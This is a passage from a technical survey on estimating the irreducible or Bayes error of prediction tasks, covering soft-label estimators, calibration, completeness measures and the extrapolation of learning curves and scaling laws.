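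The estimated floor can be too high, if the fitted distribution makes two classes overlap too much, or too low, if it separates them too cleanly. A published error rate below the estimate can show that it is too high, but no published result can show that an estimate is too low, as the MNIST figure would be if it is wrong. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no obvious way to check how close their estimates are to the true floor.

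### Taking the best in-sample fit as the noise

A simpler approach is to fit a flexible family of functions to the test data themselves and treat the remaining error as noise. Kitch and Shah (2026) do this in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, a study of how people combine several ratings into an overall score. They assume only that a higher rating on any one criterion never lowers the overall score.

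One of Kitch and Shah's datasets contains Tripadvisor reviews in which guests rated a hotel's value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality from 1 to 5, and also gave an overall rating. Kitch and Shah trained their algorithm and a linear regression on 80% of the reviews and tested both on the rest. They found the non-decreasing function that best fitted the test reviews and called its error irreducible. They define a model's reducible error as its test error minus this irreducible error. The figures for all 2019 reviews are mean squared errors.

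| | Linear regression | Kitch and Shah's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Error on test reviews | 0.245 | 0.217 |
| Error of the best in-sample fit | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Estimated reducible error | 0.041 | 0.013 |

The best in-sample fit understates the noise because it also fits some of the noise. Suppose every combination of ratings occurred five times and the model family could fit each combination separately. The average of five noisy scores is closer to those scores than the true mean is, so the remaining error averages only four fifths of the noise variance. If every combination occurred once, the fit would be perfect and the estimated noise would be zero.

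Kitch and Shah's estimate of reducible error is biased upward, not downward as they conclude, because it subtracts too little noise. If the true noise were 0.210, for example, the reducible errors would be 0.035 and 0.007, both lower than the estimates. The shortcut does understate the algorithm's relative advantage, as they also say. The gap between the two models is 0.028 whatever the noise, which is a 69% reduction from the estimated 0.041 but an 80% reduction from 0.035.

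The comparison between the models is therefore sound, but the 0.013 is not a reliable measure of how far the algorithm is from the lowest possible error. If the in-sample fit understated the noise by just 6%, the algorithm would have no reducible error. The six ratings have 15,625 possible combinations, and the test set has about 66,000 reviews. The rule that scores never decrease stops the function from fitting each combination separately, but it is hard to say how much noise the function still absorbs.

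The same shortcut is much safer on another of their datasets, which has about 27,900 peer reviews and only 64 possible combinations of ratings. Each combination appears hundreds of times on average, so even a function that fitted every combination separately would understate the noise by only about 0.2%.

The function family can also be too restrictive. If some guests prefer a less central hotel, a non-decreasing function cannot represent this, and its approximation error will count as noise. A rigid family with plenty of data therefore usually gives an estimated floor that is too high. The estimate is usually too low when the family is flexible and there are few repeats. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies cannot treat the estimate as an upper or lower bound.

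### Why no method works for every distribution

All these methods assume either that similar inputs have similar label probabilities or that the fitted model family has the right form. Without an assumption of this kind, estimation can fail completely.

Suppose there are a billion possible inputs, all equally likely, and the evaluator has 1,000 labelled examples. Consider two worlds:

- In the *fixed-label world*, someone tossed a fair coin once for each input, long ago, and wrote the results in a table. The label of an input never changes. A predictor that knows the table is never wrong, so the Bayes error is 0.
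- In the *coin-flip world*, a fresh coin toss decides the label every time an input comes up. No predictor can do better than chance, so the Bayes error is 0.5.

An evaluator can tell the two worlds apart only by seeing the same input twice. But 1,000 examples form 499,500 pairs, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of a match, so the probability of any repeat is about 1 in 2,000. Without a repeat, the labels in either world are 1,000 independent fair coin tosses.

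Any estimator therefore gives essentially the same estimates in both worlds, although the Bayes error is 0.5 in the coin-flip world and 0 in the fixed-label world. An estimate of 0.25 is off by 0.25 in both, and any other estimate is further off in at least one, so every estimator has an expected error of almost 0.25 or more in at least one world. For example, an estimate based on nearest neighbours would be 0.5 in both worlds, because neighbours would have different labels half the time. An estimate based on the best in-sample fit of an unrestricted model family would be zero in both, because the fit would be perfect.

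A lower bound fails for the same reason. If no input repeats, a fixed table that maps each input to a label could have produced the data, whatever the labels are, and the best possible error would then be zero. We cannot rule this out from the data alone.

With a million examples, the evaluator would expect about 500 repeated pairs. The labels would agree in every pair in the fixed-label world and disagree in about half the pairs in the coin-flip world, so the evaluator could tell the two apart. With a large enough set of possible inputs, though, repeats would again be too rare for this. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi set an exercise showing that for every sample size and every method of estimating the limiting nearest-neighbour error, some distribution makes the estimate's expected error at least 0.25, or arbitrarily close to it. Since the limit always lies between 0 and 0.5, ignoring the data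 and always answering 0.25 would do as well in the worst case as any other method.

In that exercise, the troublesome distribution can change with the sample size. One might hope that for any single distribution, the error would eventually fall at some predictable rate. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation*, proved that it need not. Take any method of estimating the Bayes error, and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that falls to zero, however slowly. Then there is one fixed distribution for which

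E|estimate from n examples − L*| ≥ aₙ for infinitely many n

One can picture such a distribution as a mixture of many blocks of inputs, each with more inputs and a smaller share of the probability than the last. When the sample is large enough to contain repeated inputs from one block, it still has too few repeats from the next to determine whether that block's labels are fixed or coin flips. If the blocks' shares of the probability shrink slowly enough, the estimation error also shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

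Devroye and colleagues extended the theorem to squared loss. In the original construction, η is always 0, ½ or 1, and for these values the label's variance, η(1 − η), is exactly half of min(η, 1 − η). The lowest possible expected squared loss is therefore half the Bayes error, so a method that could estimate one at a guaranteed rate could also estimate the other.

Despite the theorem, accurate estimation is still possible for some distributions, and some methods converge to the Bayes error for every distribution as the data grow. But nobody can say how much data is enough without assuming something about the distribution, so a margin of error for the Bayes error always depends on such an assumption. Devroye and colleagues add that no number of simulations can show that one method is universally superior.

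Learning has the same limitation. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, cite an earlier proof that for any learning method, there are distributions on which its error approaches the Bayes error arbitrarily slowly. In the worst case, estimating only the Bayes error, rather than learning a whole rule, does not avoid this problem. Collecting several labels for the same input does, because it provides the repeats that ordinary data lack.

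### What smoothness buys

The usual assumption is that the conditional mean is *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that for some constant K, moving a distance r in the input space changes the mean by at most K × r. A moderate K rules out the fixed-label world, where the label can be certain to be 1 at one input and certain to be 0 at a nearby one.

Under this assumption, and with bounded outcomes, Devroye and colleagues prove a guaranteed rate for the estimator that halves squared differences. With d inputs and n examples, its expected error is at most a constant times

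- n^−1/2 when d is 3 or 4
- n^−2/d when d is 5 or more

One rate comes from chance in the outcomes, which contributes an error of order n^−1/2, as with any average. The other comes from the distance between neighbours. If n points fill a cube in d dimensions, neighbours are typically about n^−1/d apart. Their conditional means then differ by at most about K × n^−1/d, and the bias is half the square of that, or order n^−2/d. Above four dimensions, this bias shrinks more slowly than the chance error and determines the overall rate. For one or two inputs, splitting the sample already achieves n^−1/2.

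The best possible error is harder to estimate in high dimensions because the data points are sparse. If a million points divide a cube equally, each point's region is about a quarter as wide as the cube in ten dimensions and 87% as wide in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbour is therefore hardly similar to it.

The table shows how many times more data each method needs to halve its guaranteed error. The first two methods estimate the best possible error under squared loss. The third, the single-radius version of Noshad and colleagues' overlap estimator, estimates the Bayes error and assumes Lipschitz densities.

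| Number of inputs | Halved squared differences | Sample splitting | Overlap with one radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 10 | 32 | 64 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2.1 million |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

These guarantees cover the worst distribution that satisfies the assumptions, so the estimation error on a real dataset may be much smaller. For example, the inputs may be so strongly correlated that the points lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. But the guarantees hold only if the assumptions do, and the rates leave out a constant that depends on K. An evaluator needs a value for K to calculate an actual margin of error, and K can't be safely estimated from the data, because a function that jumps between neighbouring points can still be Lipschitz with an enormous K.

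Compressing the inputs into a few numbers before looking for neighbours may help, because it shortens the distances between them. But if the compression loses information about the label, it can raise the lowest possible error. The estimate then applies to the compressed inputs and may be too high for the original ones.

Gottschling and colleagues avoid assumptions about the distribution by answering a narrower question. They choose thresholds for how much measurement noise could have changed an input or an outcome. For each selected case, they collect the outcomes of other cases within either threshold and attach them all to the selected case's input, which produces a new dataset with several outcomes for the same input. If the average distance between those outcomes is K̄, the lowest average error that any kind of model could achieve on the new dataset is between K̄/2 and K̄.

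These bounds require no assumption about sampling, but they depend on the thresholds and apply to the constructed dataset. Gottschling and colleagues call their comparisons with models' scores on the original data descriptive only. To apply the bounds to future cases, an evaluator would again have to assume that cases within the thresholds have similar outcome probabilities.

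## Estimating the best possible error from repeated labels

With several independent labels for the same input, an evaluator can estimate η there without assuming anything about how it changes between neighbouring inputs, an assumption they would need with only one label per input. If 70 of 100 people choose label 1 for a photograph, η for that photograph is probably close to 0.7, whatever similar photographs look like. The impossibility theorem also doesn't apply to repeated labels, because an evaluator with a second label for each of 20 inputs could almost certainly distinguish the fixed-label world from the coin-flip world.

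### Averaging the smaller probability

The Bayes error is the mean of min(η, 1 − η), so anyone who has η for a random sample of items can estimate it with an average. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed doing this with soft labels:

estimated Bayes error = (1/n) × sum of min(ηᵢ, 1 − ηᵢ)

If the soft labels are the true probabilities, the estimate is right on average, and with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

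√(log(2/δ)/(8n))

For 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0068, or about 0.7 percentage points. It depends on the number of items, n, but not on how many measurements describe each item, so it avoids the problem that made neighbourhood methods unusable in a hundred dimensions. The estimator does not use the inputs, so a hospital could apply it to its doctors' stated probabilities without storing patient records.

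True probabilities are rarely available, so researchers usually substitute the share of annotators who chose label 1. This makes the estimate of Bayes error too low. For example, an item whose true probability of label 1 is η = 0.6 contributes 0.40 to the true Bayes error. With three annotators, all three agree with probability 0.28, and the item contributes 0 to the estimate. Otherwise they split two to one, and it contributes 1/3. Its expected contribution is therefore 0.72 × 1/3 = 0.24.

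| Labels per item | η = 0.9 | η = 0.6 | η = 0.5 | Types A, B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.090 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.149 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.098 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.395 | 0.44 | 0.209 |
| True value | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.210 |

Labelling more items reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias. The bias is largest near η = 0.5, where chance often moves the observed share away from one half, and a move in either direction lowers the item's contribution to the estimated error.

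Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if the evaluator also knows which label is more likely for each item. The evaluator can then take the share of annotators who chose the less likely label, even where it is above one half, and average it across items, which requires only one label per item. But anyone who knows the more likely label for every item already has the best possible classifier, so this method is seldom available.

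Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that with m labels per item the bias is never upward, and that an item lowers the estimate by at most the smaller of

η(1 − η)/(m|2η − 1|) and √(π/(2m))

Doubling the number of labels per item therefore halves the limit on the bias for items whose label probability is well away from one half, but halving it for items at one half takes four times as many labels. In simulations with two partly overlapping Gaussian classes, the bias was almost inversely proportional to the number of labels per item.

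They illustrate the result with a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images with about 50 labels each. They put the earlier limit from Ishida and colleagues at 0.557, which is uninformative because the Bayes error for two classes cannot exceed 0.5. The formula in the 2022 paper has a smaller constant and gives 0.415, which is only slightly more useful. The new limit is 0.00276.

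That figure assumes that the Bayes error is at most 0.0005, the test error of an existing classifier. Under that assumption, the estimate is at most 0.0005 too low even without the new formula, because the estimate is never negative. With 50 labels per item, the formula improves on this simple argument only when the assumed limit on the Bayes error is above about 2.5%.

### Two labels are enough for squared loss

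Under squared loss, the floor at an item is η(1 − η). Two independent labels differ with probability 2η(1 − η), so half the disagreement rate is an unbiased estimate of the floor. For types A, B and C, two labels disagree on 29.8% of items, so the floor is 0.149. With 1,000 items, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.007. If an item has m labels and k of them are 1, averaging the estimate over all pairs of labels gives k(m − k)/(m(m − 1)), which is also unbiased.

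The expected value of any statistic computed from m labels is a polynomial in η of degree at most m. The squared-loss floor is a polynomial of degree two, so two labels are enough for an unbiased estimate. The Bayes error is min(η, 1 − η), which has a corner at one half. No polynomial has a corner, so no finite number of labels can give an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error for every η. The log-loss floor has the same problem because entropy is not a polynomial either.

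By the Cover–Hart argument, the Bayes error is between half the disagreement rate and the full rate, or between 0.149 and 0.298 for the three types. Two labels per item give this range at any sample size, apart from sampling noise, whereas nearest neighbours give it only as the sample size approaches infinity.

The upper end of the range shows that a model can exceed the agreement rate between annotators without any leak or trick, so that rate is not a ceiling for models, although people often treat it as one. If η is 0.8 for every item, two annotators agree 68% of the time, while a model that always picks the more common label agrees with an annotator 80% of the time.

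### Three annotators per item

Many datasets have only about three annotators per item, and with so few labels the estimated Bayes error depends heavily on the method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines GoEmotions, a collection of short texts with an average of 3.41 annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the direct estimate of the Bayes error was 0.258, while a Bayesian estimator designed for small samples gave 0.391.

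Estimates of the irreducible share of one public classifier's error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator. An evaluator could have reported that better learning might remove more than half of the errors (at 0.38) or that the classifier had already passed the theoretical limit (at 1.03). The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible.

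Some disagreement comes from carelessness rather than ambiguity in the text. Inoshita fitted a model in which each annotator sometimes answers at random, and removing this noise lowered the direct estimate from 0.258 to 0.197. This correction is appropriate if the test labels have been cleaned. If they still contain individual annotators' slips, those slips count toward the best possible error, because no model can predict them.

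Inoshita also avoids using the same labels twice, by estimating the Bayes error from one group of annotators and scoring the classifier against another. Splitting the annotators also provides a check on the direct estimate, because the majority vote of three annotators can be scored as a prediction of a fourth annotator's label. This vote is a real predictor, so its expected error cannot be below the Bayes error. For types A, B and C, its expected error is 0.255, the same as for the learner with three labels per type, while the direct estimate from three labels is 0.149. The true Bayes error, 0.21, lies between them.

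### When the annotators do a different task

More annotators would fix the bias, but they would not help if their task differed from the process that produced the benchmark's labels. CIFAR-10H, a set of extra labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, has this problem. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two in four different ways and used these labels to estimate the Bayes error of each version. A Vision Transformer image classifier had a test error below the estimated Bayes error in all four versions, and its test error on one was only 0.05%.

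They first suspected that the classifier had overfitted the test set. Its error rose slightly on ciFAIR-10, which replaces test pictures that duplicate training pictures, and much more on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. But it stayed below the estimated Bayes error on both.

The more likely explanation is that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10H were labelled differently. CIFAR-10 was built by searching the internet for each class name, shrinking the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and asking people to remove the mistakes, so each label came mostly from a search that found the full-size picture. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the small version and had to choose among ten classes. They were less certain, so their labels have a higher Bayes error than the original ones. This also weakens the 0.00276 limit, which combines the CIFAR-10H labels with a classifier's error on the original labels.

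Ishida and colleagues then scored the Vision Transformer against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H annotations. Its error rose to the estimated minimum or slightly above it, so they concluded that the model had reached, or nearly reached, the Bayes error for those labels.

This result is good evidence that the classifier usually picks the annotators' majority label, but it doesn't test the estimate. If 80% of a picture's annotators chose "animal", a classifier that answers "animal" is wrong on 20% of the labels drawn from those annotations, and any other answer is wrong on 80%. No classifier can have an average error below the estimate in such a comparison, even if the estimate is wrong. The same applies to Fashion-MNIST-H, for which Ishida and colleagues collected new labels for pictures of clothing. They estimated a Bayes error of 3.48% for a two-class version, and a standard classifier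 had an error of 3.85%.

The estimate can also be too low when the labelers see more than the model does. Doctors who label full-size scans will agree more often than they would if they saw the small versions given to the model. When an event decides the label, as with a loan default, repeated labels are not available because each loan has only one outcome. Asking ten loan officers whether a borrower will default measures how much the officers agree, and they could all agree and be wrong.

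### Correcting soft labels with ordinary ones

A possible remedy is to adjust the soft labels using ordinary labels from the right process. Ishida and colleagues did this for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They averaged the reviewers' scores for each paper, giving more weight to confident reviewers. They then used the final decisions to fit a curve from average score to probability of acceptance, a method called Platt scaling. The estimated Bayes error ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022.

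Fitting such a curve can calibrate the scores, but Ushio and colleagues point out that calibrated scores can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. If two equally common classes never overlap, the Bayes error is zero. Giving every item a soft label of 0.5 is still perfectly calibrated, but it estimates the Bayes error as 0.5.

Perfectly calibrated soft labels can make the estimate too high but not too low. Each label is the average η of the items that share it, and averaging can hide differences that a better predictor would use. If a score identifies type A but does not separate B from C, then B and C both get their average η of 0.44, and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.27 instead of 0.21. A score that merged A and B would leave the estimate at 0.21, because the best answer for both is 1. The ICLR figures are therefore best read as the lowest possible error for a predictor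 that sees only the average score, and someone who read the papers might do better.

Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which needs one soft label and one ordinary label per item.

1. Sort the items by soft label.
2. Find the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that is closest to the ordinary labels in squared error.
3. Average the smaller of each fitted probability and its complement.

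For example, suppose ten sorted items have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The fit averages neighbouring labels wherever they are out of order. It assigns 0 to the first item, 1/3 to the next three, 2/3 to the next three and 1 to the last three, which gives an estimated Bayes error of 0.2.

Only the order of the soft labels matters here, so annotators can be too cautious or too confident as long as a higher soft label always means a higher η. Under this condition, Ushio and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate shrinks at least as fast as n^−1/3, so halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many items. If the soft labels are shares of m annotators, random variation disturbs their order and adds a term proportional to 1/√m, which more items cannot remove. If the order is wrong for some other reason, the estimate will tend to be too high in large samples, as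 it is for a score that merges B with C.

In an experiment with 10,000 artificial points, the soft labels were closer to one half than the true probabilities were. This made the uncorrected estimate of the Bayes error much too high, and isotonic calibration brought it close to the true value. When the soft labels were averages of a few sampled labels, adding more labels per item made the uncorrected estimate worse, presumably because the downward bias from few labels had been cancelling part of the upward bias from the distorted soft labels.

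The choice of calibration method matters. Beta calibration, which fits a three-parameter curve, did badly with these sampled labels even though its curve had the right form for the distortion. On real data, isotonic calibration and Platt scaling were among the best methods in tests that injected known label noise.

### Balanced error and ranking

The error rate is a poor summary when one class is rare. If 1% of cases have label 1, a model that always predicts 0 has an error rate of only 1%. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extends the soft-label method to two measures that evaluators often prefer in this situation.

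The *balanced error rate* is the average of the error rates within the two classes. Let θ be the share of cases with label 1. A mistake on a case with label 1 then has a weight of 1/(2θ), and a mistake on a case with label 0 has a weight of 1/(2(1 − θ)). Choosing the cheaper answer at every input gives

lowest balanced error = ½ E[min(η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ))]

The best answer is now 1 wherever η is above θ. For types A, B and C, θ is 0.67, so the best answer for type B, with η = 0.6, changes from 1 to 0. The lowest possible balanced error is 0.240, compared with 0.287 for the rule with the lowest ordinary error.

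The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that a random case with label 1 gets a higher score than a random case with label 0, counting ties as half. The best ranking is by η. For two independent cases with probabilities η and η′, this ranking fails when the case with the lower probability has label 1 and the other has label 0. Dividing the chance of a failure by the chance that the labels differ gives

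highest AUC = 1 − E[min(η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η))]/(2θ(1 − θ))

For the three types this is 0.814.

Both formulas depend on θ, which the evaluator can estimate from the ordinary labels. A rare class makes the optimal AUC much harder to estimate. With exact soft labels for 10,000 items and a known θ, the guaranteed 95% margin is 0.04 if the classes are equally common, but 0.19 if one makes up 1% of the items.

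Isotonic calibration also works for these measures. On 10,000 artificial points with θ = 0.2, it gave estimates near the true optimum whether the soft labels were too cautious or too confident. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives a similar formula for errors with unequal weights, E[min((1 − α)η, α(1 − η))], where α is the weight on a false positive and can differ between groups of people.

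### Repeated outcomes in behavioural science

Experiments on human behaviour often produce repeats without any annotators, because many people answer the same question. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, used such repeats to measure how much of the predictable variation a theory captures. They define a theory's *completeness* as

(baseline error − theory's error)/(baseline error − lowest possible error)

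This equals one minus the ratio of the theory's excess error to the baseline's. A weaker baseline therefore makes every theory look more complete.

In one dataset used by Fudenberg and colleagues, 179 students stated the certain payment they thought was as good as each of 50 lotteries. To estimate the lowest possible error, the researchers used *table lookup*, which predicts the average training answer for the same lottery. They tested every method on answers that were not used to train it.

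| Method | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the lottery (baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Table lookup | 65.58 | 100% |

Cumulative prospect theory assumes that people may distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Its error is large, but almost all of it comes from differences between answers to the same lottery. A new theory that used only the prizes and their probabilities could therefore hardly do better on these data, though information about the person answering might help a great deal.

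Completeness can also change a comparison between datasets. In predictions of people's first moves in simple games, one theory reduced the error rate from 0.66 to 0.49 for one set of games and from 0.66 to 0.44 for another. The theory's completeness was about the same on both sets, at 68% and 67%, because table lookup also had a lower error rate on the second set, 0.34 compared with 0.41 on the first.

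Table lookup slightly overestimates the floor because each average comes from a limited number of answers. In an appendix, Fudenberg and colleagues propose subtracting this sampling error, though their published percentages do not include the correction. For the lotteries, they estimate the correction as 9, the square of the standard error of the table's test score. This is a mistake because that standard error measures how much the score varies between test sets, not how much the table's predictions vary. Its square also has the wrong units, because stating the payments in cents would multiply the table's error by 10,000 but the correction by 100 million.

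The right correction is much smaller than 9. Each average comes from about 160 training answers, so its variance is 1/160 that of a single answer, and the table's expected error is 161/160 of the floor. The floor is therefore about 65.2, and prospect theory's completeness is 94%, rather than the 77% obtained by subtracting 9. By the same reasoning, the table's error with a tenth of the data should be 69.2, and Fudenberg and colleagues measured 69.5.

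Even a small correction matters when little of the outcome is predictable. In another task, people made up sequences of eight coin flips, and the theories predicted the last flip from the first seven. The baseline had a squared error of 0.25, the best theory 0.2492 and the table 0.2441, so the theory's completeness was 14%. The table has 128 rows, which implies a sampling error of about 0.0016. Subtracting this from the table's error lowers the completeness to about 11%.

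Liang (2025) points out in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that table lookup needs many outcomes for each distinct input, so it is unsuitable for most data from outside the laboratory. Researchers can replace the table with a flexible machine-learning model, and several studies that did so found economic theories to be nearly complete. But a flexible model has excess error of its own, so its score overestimates the lowest possible error and makes every theory look more complete than it is.

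## Using learning curves to find the error that more data would remove

A flexible model's test error overestimates the floor partly because the model has learned from a limited sample. An evaluator can estimate that part without knowing the floor, by training the same kind of model on samples of different sizes. The result is a *learning curve*, the model's expected error as a function of the number of training examples, n. Many learning curves are close to

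error(n) = c + a·n^−b

In the learning curve a·n^−b + c, n is the number of training examples, c is the limit that the error approaches as n grows, a determines how far above the limit the curve starts, and b determines how fast it falls. For a model trained on n examples, more data would remove a·n^−b of the error and leave c.

### Measuring and fitting the curve

1. Set aside a test set and shuffle the remaining cases.
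2. Train one model on the first 1,000 cases in the shuffled list, another on the first 2,000, another on the first 4,000, and so on.
3. Repeat with new shuffles, and average the test errors at each size.
4. Find the c, a and b that best fit the averages, starting the search from many different values.
5. Resample the shuffles and repeat the whole fit each time, to see how much c varies.

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built their training sets this way in *Scaling Laws for Code*, using one shuffled list, so each larger set contained all the smaller ones. Nesting makes the differences between sizes less noisy, because an odd case affects every size that includes it. Repeating the shuffle averages out the effect of such cases, but less well as the sample approaches the whole list, because the samples then contain nearly the same cases. It also doesn't correct for an unlucky test set, which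 shifts the whole curve, including c.

Each training-set size needs its own complete training run. Large networks usually train with a learning rate that decreases on a schedule. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the actual run clearly worsened the result. A checkpoint from halfway through a long run would therefore overstate the error at that size.

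Some researchers leave out c and fit a straight line to the errors on logarithmic axes. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) tried this on six language models, with model size in place of n. Leaving out c reduced the estimated exponent by nearly half and increased the squared error of the fit almost tenfold.

### An example with a known limit

Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of 20 independent standard Gaussian features, plus noise with variance 1. The lowest possible expected squared error is 1. Least squares estimates the 20 weights from n cases, and its excess error on a new case is, on average, the sum of the squared errors in the weights. For Gaussian features this sum has an expected value of 20/(n − 21), so

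expected test error = 1 + 20/(n − 21)

The values are 1.690 at n = 50, 1.253 at n = 100 and 1.112 at n = 200.

Assuming that the excess falls as 1/n makes the estimated limit too low, because the true curve falls faster than that when n is not much larger than the number of features. An evaluator who doesn't know the formula above might make this assumption and calculate the limit from two sizes, using c = 2 × error(2n) − error(n). The errors at 50 and 100 give c = 0.82, and the errors at 100 and 200 give 0.97, while the true floor is 1. These are exact expected errors, so the difference is not due to noise.

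Letting the exponent vary does not solve the problem. The curve that passes through all three points has b = 1.63 and c = 1.04, which is too high.

Real measurements add noise. With one training sample per size, the estimate from 100 and 200 cases has a standard error of about 0.12 if the samples are separate and 0.09 if they are nested, even with an unlimited test set. Averaging over 100 independent nested pairs would reduce the 0.09 to about 0.009, which is smaller than the error from assuming the wrong curve shape.

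### Different limits that fit equally well

Changes in c, a and b can offset each other, so a curve with a lower limit and a slower decay may look almost the same over the sample sizes available to an evaluator. The table compares 0.10 + 0.20(n/1,000)^−0.30 with 0.05 + 0.25(n/1,000)^−0.217.

| Training cases | Error with limit 0.10 | Error with limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
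| 4,000 | 0.232 | 0.235 |
| 16,000 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.125 | 0.106 |

With 10,000 test cases, an error rate near 0.23 has a standard error of 0.004, so measurements at up to 16,000 training cases could hardly distinguish these curves. But reaching an error of 0.12 would take about 2.2 million training cases on the first curve and 350,000 on the second. Reaching 0.09 would be impossible on the first and take 4.7 million on the second. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) describes Snoopy, a tool that estimates how many extra samples are needed to reach a target accuracy. Such an estimate is useful only if it is reported with its uncertainty.

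In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found the same ambiguity in curves for language models. On artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 75 in the amount of computing they predicted for a given loss. On four sets of real training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146.

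Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore search for all the curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. They rewrite the formula so that raising any parameter never lowers a prediction within the measured range. They divide the possible parameter values into boxes. The predictions at a box's lowest and highest corners bound every prediction inside it, so they can discard a box once its bounds rule out a good fit. The remaining boxes give the range of predictions at a larger scale.

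For a single learning curve, a simpler method does nearly the same thing. The evaluator fixes c at a series of values, refits a and b for each, and reports the range of c values that fit almost as well as the best one. This range reflects ambiguity in the fit but not random variation between training runs, so the evaluator still needs the resampled shuffles.

### What the limit contains

Even a perfectly measured limit can be above the floor. Estimation error disappears as n grows, but approximation error does not, and optimisation error may persist too:

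c = floor + remaining approximation error + remaining optimisation error

In Rosenberg's experiment with decision trees, the Bayes error was 0.1 and the depth-three trees had an approximation error of 0.05. If he had fitted them perfectly to larger and larger samples, their learning curve would have levelled off at 0.15. A flat curve shows that more data would not help this learner, but a different learner might do much better.

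To separate the parts of the error, an evaluator has to vary the sample size, the model family and the amount of training one at a time. Suppose the 20 features in the regression example contribute a variance of 4 to the outcome, of which the last ten contribute 0.25. One learner uses all 20 features and trains fully. Another uses only the first ten. A third uses all 20 but stops training when each weight is at 90% of its least-squares value.

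| Learner | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, full training | 1.690 | 1.253 | 1.112 | 1.00 |
| First ten features | 1.571 | 1.390 | 1.316 | 1.25 |
| All features, stopped early | 1.599 | 1.245 | 1.131 | 1.04 |

Varying only the sample size shows how much error more data would remove from a given learner. At 200 cases, that error is 0.112 for the fully trained learner with all the features and 0.066 for the learner with ten features.

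An evaluator can identify a difference in approximation error between two model families by training each fully and comparing the limits of their learning curves. The limits of 1.25 and 1.00 show that the ten-feature family has at least 0.25 of approximation error. Comparing the errors at 50 cases would be misleading, because the ten-feature learner has the lower error there. Its smaller family adds 0.25 to its error, but it has only half as many weights to estimate.

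Varying the amount of training while keeping the model family and sample fixed identifies optimisation error. The effect of further training also depends on the sample size. Training to completion lowers the error at 200 cases but raises it at 50, where stopping early keeps the model from fitting noise. Stopping early raises the error only above about 116 cases.

None of these comparisons identifies the floor. If every model family the evaluator tries misses the same pattern in the data, all the limits will be too high. The lowest limit is an upper bound on the floor only if the extrapolation is right, and in the regression example the extrapolated limit was 0.82 when the floor was 1. An error that some model has achieved is a safer upper bound.

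### The constant in language-model scaling laws

Developers of language models fit learning curves with two variables, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted their log loss with

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula comes from a split like the one in the opening section. E is the floor, the second term is approximation error, and the third covers error from both limited data and unfinished optimisation. The formula cannot separate these two sources because each model made roughly one pass through its data, so a larger D meant both more examples and more training steps.

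The 2022 estimate of E was 1.69 nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 runs from the colours and positions of points on a published chart, and obtained 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. The original team confirmed that the estimates differed because they had averaged a quantity over the runs instead of summing it, which made the fitting program stop too early.

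The correction matters most for the error that more data would remove. The two fits give these values for Chinchilla, the model from the 2022 work, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Part of the loss (nats per token) | 2022 fit | 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Limited model size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Limited data and training | 0.142 | 0.075 |

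The total changes by less than 3%, but the part due to limited data and training falls by almost half.

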